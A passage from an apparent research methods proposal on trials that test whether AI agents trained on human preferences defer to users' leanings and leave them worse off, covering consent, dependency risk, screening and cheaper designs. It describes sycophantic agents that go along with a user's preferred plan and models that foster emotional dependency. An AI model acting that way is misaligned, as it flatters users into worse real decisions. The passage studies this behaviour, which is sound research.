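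Participants would watch for the bias if they knew which one the trial was about, so they can't give fully informed consent. Researchers can tell them that the agents differ, that some may give poorer advice and that a full explanation will follow. Chen and colleagues' users had agreed to the collection of statistical data, which is enough for analysing records but not for assigning someone a worse adviser. *Living with AI Companions* describes asking for consent again before the second survey, which would suit a follow-up that may ask people about a choice they regret. Akbulut and colleagues let participants have their answers and message logs permanently deleted after learning the study's purpose in the debrief.

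The main risk in the insurance task is that a participant might later apply the agent's bad advice to her real health insurance. The debrief should give everyone the correct calculation, and the trial should exclude people who are about to choose a real plan.

Trials on personal topics carry greater risks. Kirk and colleagues looked for what they consider a sign of dependency, in which participants came to like their model less but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. If deference had a comparable effect, a group of 605 would include about 26 additional cases. The pattern is based on self-reports and isn't a diagnosis, but a trial should be prepared for this kind of harm.

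Their participants received educational resources every week and a longer debrief at the end, and could press a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers. They pressed it only for technical problems. The button may work for sudden distress, but it evidently didn't reveal the gradual pattern, which emerged only when the researchers analysed several weeks of answers together. The monitor should look at such trends during the trial.

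Vulnerable people are hard to screen out. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of an affirming assistant weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice, so excluding people with those traits might protect few of those affected. A first trial should still exclude anyone in a crisis, but its results then wouldn't show that the agent is safe for people in a crisis, and the developer shouldn't release it to them on that evidence.

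### A cheaper version

The full trial is expensive even without the cost of training. The insurance payments alone would average about $53 each, or $128,000 in total. Paying out on the choices of only one in ten participants, selected at random, would reduce the total to about $13,000, though people may take their choices less seriously.

A team that can run models but not train them can replace the SFT-only and immediate versions with the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from before and after preference training. Preference training made one of these models give way more readily and the other less readily, so a trial with both could show whether users' results also change in opposite directions. We would learn little about human raters from it, because models supplied much of the preference data, and there would be no debiased version to isolate the effect of deference.

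If the team has only a commercial model, it can write two sets of instructions for the agent, one to recommend whichever plan fits the user's stated goal and the other to go along with the plan she is leaning toward. This tests the last two links but not the first. With one comparison and the same dropout as before, the team needs about 454 people in each group. The team asks each user for her goal at the start and a rating at the end, records which plan she takes, and sends her three questions four weeks later.

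Behavior set by instructions is easier to undo than behavior set by training. When Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask a model to change its manner partway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25. The team should therefore check in the transcripts that each agent kept following its instructions. A steering vector is harder to undo, but it requires an open model and some training.

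A team with a deployed agent can also get more precise estimates from the ratings it already has. Chen and colleagues collected at least 150 ratings per version, enough on their own to reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 or larger. Their method of predicting the missing ratings narrowed the uncertainty by about 40%, as much as collecting 2.7 times as many ratings would. If the method worked equally well elsewhere, 150 ratings would give the precision of about 400, enough to detect an effect of 0.20.

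That method predicts what users would have said on the spot, so it can't replace the question four weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, which they expect to cost less than waiting for the outcome. A team could train such a model on the first few hundred follow-ups. It would still need to follow up a random sample of users after every update, because a new version of the agent may please people in ways that the old predictions don't cover.
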